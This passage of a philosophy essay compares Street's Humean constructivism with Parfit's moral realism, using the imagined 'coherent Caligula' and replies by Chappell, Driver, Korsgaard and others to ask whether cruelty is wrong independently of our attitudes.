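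This is a good defence of the right to keep believing that cruelty is wrong, but the coherent Caligula could use it too. He could say that he was lucky to be born without our tender feelings, and that he thinks it very unlikely that pain is bad. Chappell would reply that the two positions have the same structure but Caligula's is false. If there are independent truths about value, this reply is correct, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether there are any.

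### Street's answer to Caligula

On Street's view, nothing was valuable before life began. Creatures then evolved to value certain things because doing so helped them survive, and truths about value now depend on those attitudes. We evolved to hate breaking our bones, and breaking them is bad for us partly because we hate it, so the match between the two is no coincidence.

This does not mean that whatever a person values is valuable, because on Street's test a judgement about reasons must withstand scrutiny from the person's other values. If a man thinks he can treat foreigners worse because they are foreigners, but would give this up after thinking it through, he is mistaken even now.

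According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street holds that truth about value is always relative to a particular practical point of view, and she finds nothing alarming in this relativism. On this view, the coherent Caligula, who has already thought everything through, has reason to torture people and no reason to stop. But we judge from our own point of view, and our values give us every reason to stop him, by force if necessary. His victims also have every reason to run away or fight back.

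The theory is less permissive for real people than it sounds, because they nearly always care about several things. Seth, the boy who likes hurting people, feels bad when his mother makes him think about his victims, so he probably has a reason to stop. The man with the stick may love a dog of his own. On Street's view, though, their reasons depend on these other feelings, so a man who lost the feelings would lose the reasons too.

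Someone might try to avoid this by fixing the meaning of "wrong" to whatever we oppose with the attitudes we actually have, but Street thinks this achieves nothing. Jabbing dogs for fun would then have been wrong even if we had evolved to enjoy it, because the word would still refer to our present attitudes. Caligula could equally fix the word to his own attitudes, and then he and we would each speak truly in our own language while talking past each other.

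To make her view easier to accept, Street compares moral commitments with love. A woman might never have met her husband, but this does not make her love him any less. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that the strength of love differs from its authority. Love can drive someone to do what he has no good reason to do, so even a very strong aversion to cruelty might lack authority. Street's comparison is a good reply to people who think contingent attitudes must be weak, but not to Parfit, who never relied on that claim.

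Chappell argues that Street's theory defeats itself. Suppose a realist thinks, "Even if I came to value torture above everything, I still ought not to torture people", and this thought fits with all his other values. By Street's test, the thought is true. But Street also has to say that if he came to value torture in that way, he ought to torture people. To avoid the contradiction, she has to show that no possible person could coherently hold the realist's belief, and Chappell says Street accepts this. It is hard to show, since Parfit seems to have held the belief coherently for most of his life. Street could restrict the test to judgements about a person's actual circumstances, but then she would have no account of what makes judgements about other circumstances true.

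Parfit raised another difficulty about coherence in his reply to Julia Markovits, who had suggested that a desire can gain support by fitting with a person's other desires. Conflicting beliefs cannot all be true, but someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight is not irrational just because they cannot do both. Parfit also thought that coherence wrongly explains why we should want to avoid agony, since the obvious reason is that we would hate it. Street could agree that the dog's pain is our reason to untie the dog. She uses coherence only to explain what makes the pain a reason, which Parfit thought needed no further explanation.

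### Whose dislike makes pain bad

Realists often regard pain as their strongest example, and Street answers them with a second dilemma. They can define pain either as a sensation that a creature could feel without minding or as one that the creature must be disposed to avoid. Against the first definition, she imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. It seems absurd to tell him that the sensation still gives him a reason to end it, although he has other reasons to let his leg heal, such as wanting to walk. Under the second definition, the badness of pain depends on an attitude after all.

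Parfit would choose the second option, since he already held that the dog's pain is bad partly because the dog dislikes it. He could therefore accept most of Street's argument and still say that the torturer has a reason to stop.

Street discusses only the claim that pain gives a reason to the person who feels it. She thinks that if realism is false about that claim, it must also be false about the claim that other people have a reason to prevent the pain. This inference seems too quick, since she has ruled out only one kind of independence. She can still use her main argument against Parfit's claim, by asking how we could have evolved to know that the suffering of strangers and animals gives us reasons.

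### Driver and Parfit on necessity

Humean constructivists can also ask what Parfit gains by insisting that moral truths could not have been otherwise. Parfit believed that if torturing people for fun is wrong, it is wrong in all possible worlds. Julia Driver, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, thought that people who take comfort from this are relying on an illusion. In an essay to which Parfit replied in 2017, she wrote that "necessity does not provide a reassuring bedrock".

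She also doubted that mathematics could help him. Tautologies are necessary but empty, and some mathematical truths may in a sense be necessary only by accident, because no single proof unifies them. She thought that if Parfit could not explain why agony is bad, his claim that it is bad was somewhat arbitrary. Driver suggested that the badness of pain consists only in how we respond to it, and that on this view things would still matter as much as anything can.

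Parfit replied that he had not been looking for a bedrock. He had called the truth necessary because "I don't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong." He thought a fundamental truth could lack an explanation without being arbitrary. We may be unable to explain why two plus two could not equal five, but that doesn't make anyone doubt it. He also conceded that he had not discussed views like Driver's adequately in *On What Matters*, partly because he knew too little about them.

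Driver is right that saying torture is necessarily wrong adds no support to the claim that it is wrong. Anyone who doubts that torture is wrong will also doubt that it is wrong in all possible worlds, so the stronger claim will not persuade him. But Parfit's remark accurately describes what most of us find. We can easily imagine a society that approves of torturing people for fun, but we cannot imagine its approval making the torture right. Blackburn agrees in his discussion of dog-kicking, and he explains it by how firmly we oppose cruelty. Since Parfit and Blackburn both expect us to find the idea unimaginable, the fact that we do is not evidence for one of them against the other.

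### Judgements meant for everyone

People who call torture wrong seem to mean that Caligula must stop, whatever he values. Kantian constructivists object that Humeans cannot explain this claim to universal authority. The Kantians agree with Street that there are no moral truths independent of us, but they think that anyone who reasons at all is committed to some moral principles.

Korsgaard's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When they endorse an aim, they treat their own capacity to choose as something that can make the aim worth pursuing. They therefore have to value that capacity, which she calls humanity, in themselves and in others. On this view, a member of the Mafia who is loyal to his family but cannot justify his conduct by universal principles fails as a rational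 agent. If she is right, the coherent Caligula is impossible, because caring about his project commits him to valuing the people he tortures.

Critics say that a condition of something valuable need not be valuable itself, just as the grit an oyster may need to make a pearl is not itself precious. It is also hard to see why Caligula must value other people's capacity to choose just because he values his own. Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of what it is to act at all, but then she has to show that Caligula, who seems to act very efficiently, is not really acting. Onora O'Neill relies on a more modest idea, that reasoning has to use principles which many different people could share. They could not all adopt a principle of destroying one another's ability to act. Caligula might agree, but reply that he does not want to share his principles with his victims.

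Several Humeans have tried to find something closer to universal authority for morality without Kant's premises. Driver argues that social creatures naturally feel pressure to judge by general rules. Dale Dorsey (2018) thinks that someone who rejects morality is socially dysfunctional and defeats himself, though not by being inconsistent. James Lenman (2024) holds that people who have to live together over time must rule out torture for fun by deliberating together. On his view, a Caligula is a sign that politics has collapsed, and we should not expect to find a flaw in Caligula's reflections. Lenman's view explains well why we need rules that apply to a Caligula, but a Caligula could ask why he should take part in the deliberation.

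Street herself later made a more ambitious attempt. In papers published in 2016, she drew on Buddhism to describe a problem every agent faces, which is that we become attached to things and then lose them. She suggested that an ethics of compassion might be the best solution for everyone, because someone who takes up a standpoint of pure awareness no longer identifies with a single vulnerable person. If that worked, even Caligula would presumably have a reason to become compassionate. But giving up one's own point of view is very demanding, and this ethics does without the concepts of right, wrong and obligation, so it would not vindicate the usual judgement that cruelty is wrong. In the encyclopedia's November 2025 revision, Carla Bagnoli doubts that Driver, Dorsey and Lenman have substantially improved on Street's original position.

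A Humean could also say that people claim universal authority for their moral judgements even though the judgements lack it. A group gains more by telling everyone to stop being cruel than by telling only those who already care, so we may well have evolved, or learned, to talk that way. The finding that people in ten societies refused to excuse a man for sincerely thinking it praiseworthy to hit the weak fits this explanation as well as the Kantian one.

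### Whether findings about people could settle it

Street's argument relies on a claim about what causes our values, but it would not help Parfit much if psychologists proved that children learn to condemn hurting others mainly from seeing their playmates cry, and that genes have little to do with it. Street says that her dilemma is not distinctively Darwinian, and that any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out independent moral truths would do just as well. Only an explanation in which those truths helped cause our values would rescue the realist, and Parfit did not think that they cause anything.

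Findings about people could have refuted Parfit's Convergence Claim, as the discovery of a nation of coherent Caligulas would have done. Chappell thinks that Parfit need not have worried. We already know that a coherent Caligula has made no slip in his reasoning and simply starts from different assumptions, so meeting one should trouble us no more than imagining one. Disagreement between two thermometers is more worrying, because one of them has probably malfunctioned, and it might be ours. If Chappell is right, realists don't have to depend on anthropology, but they must also admit that agreement among human beings would not have given realism much support.

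Realists therefore have to accept that they cannot show that their sympathies lead to the truth to anyone who does not already share them. Kantians need an argument that a coherent Caligula is impossible, and psychologists cannot supply it by observing that no such person exists. Street has to accept that a coherent Caligula would be making no mistake, and her view does not depend on how many such people exist.
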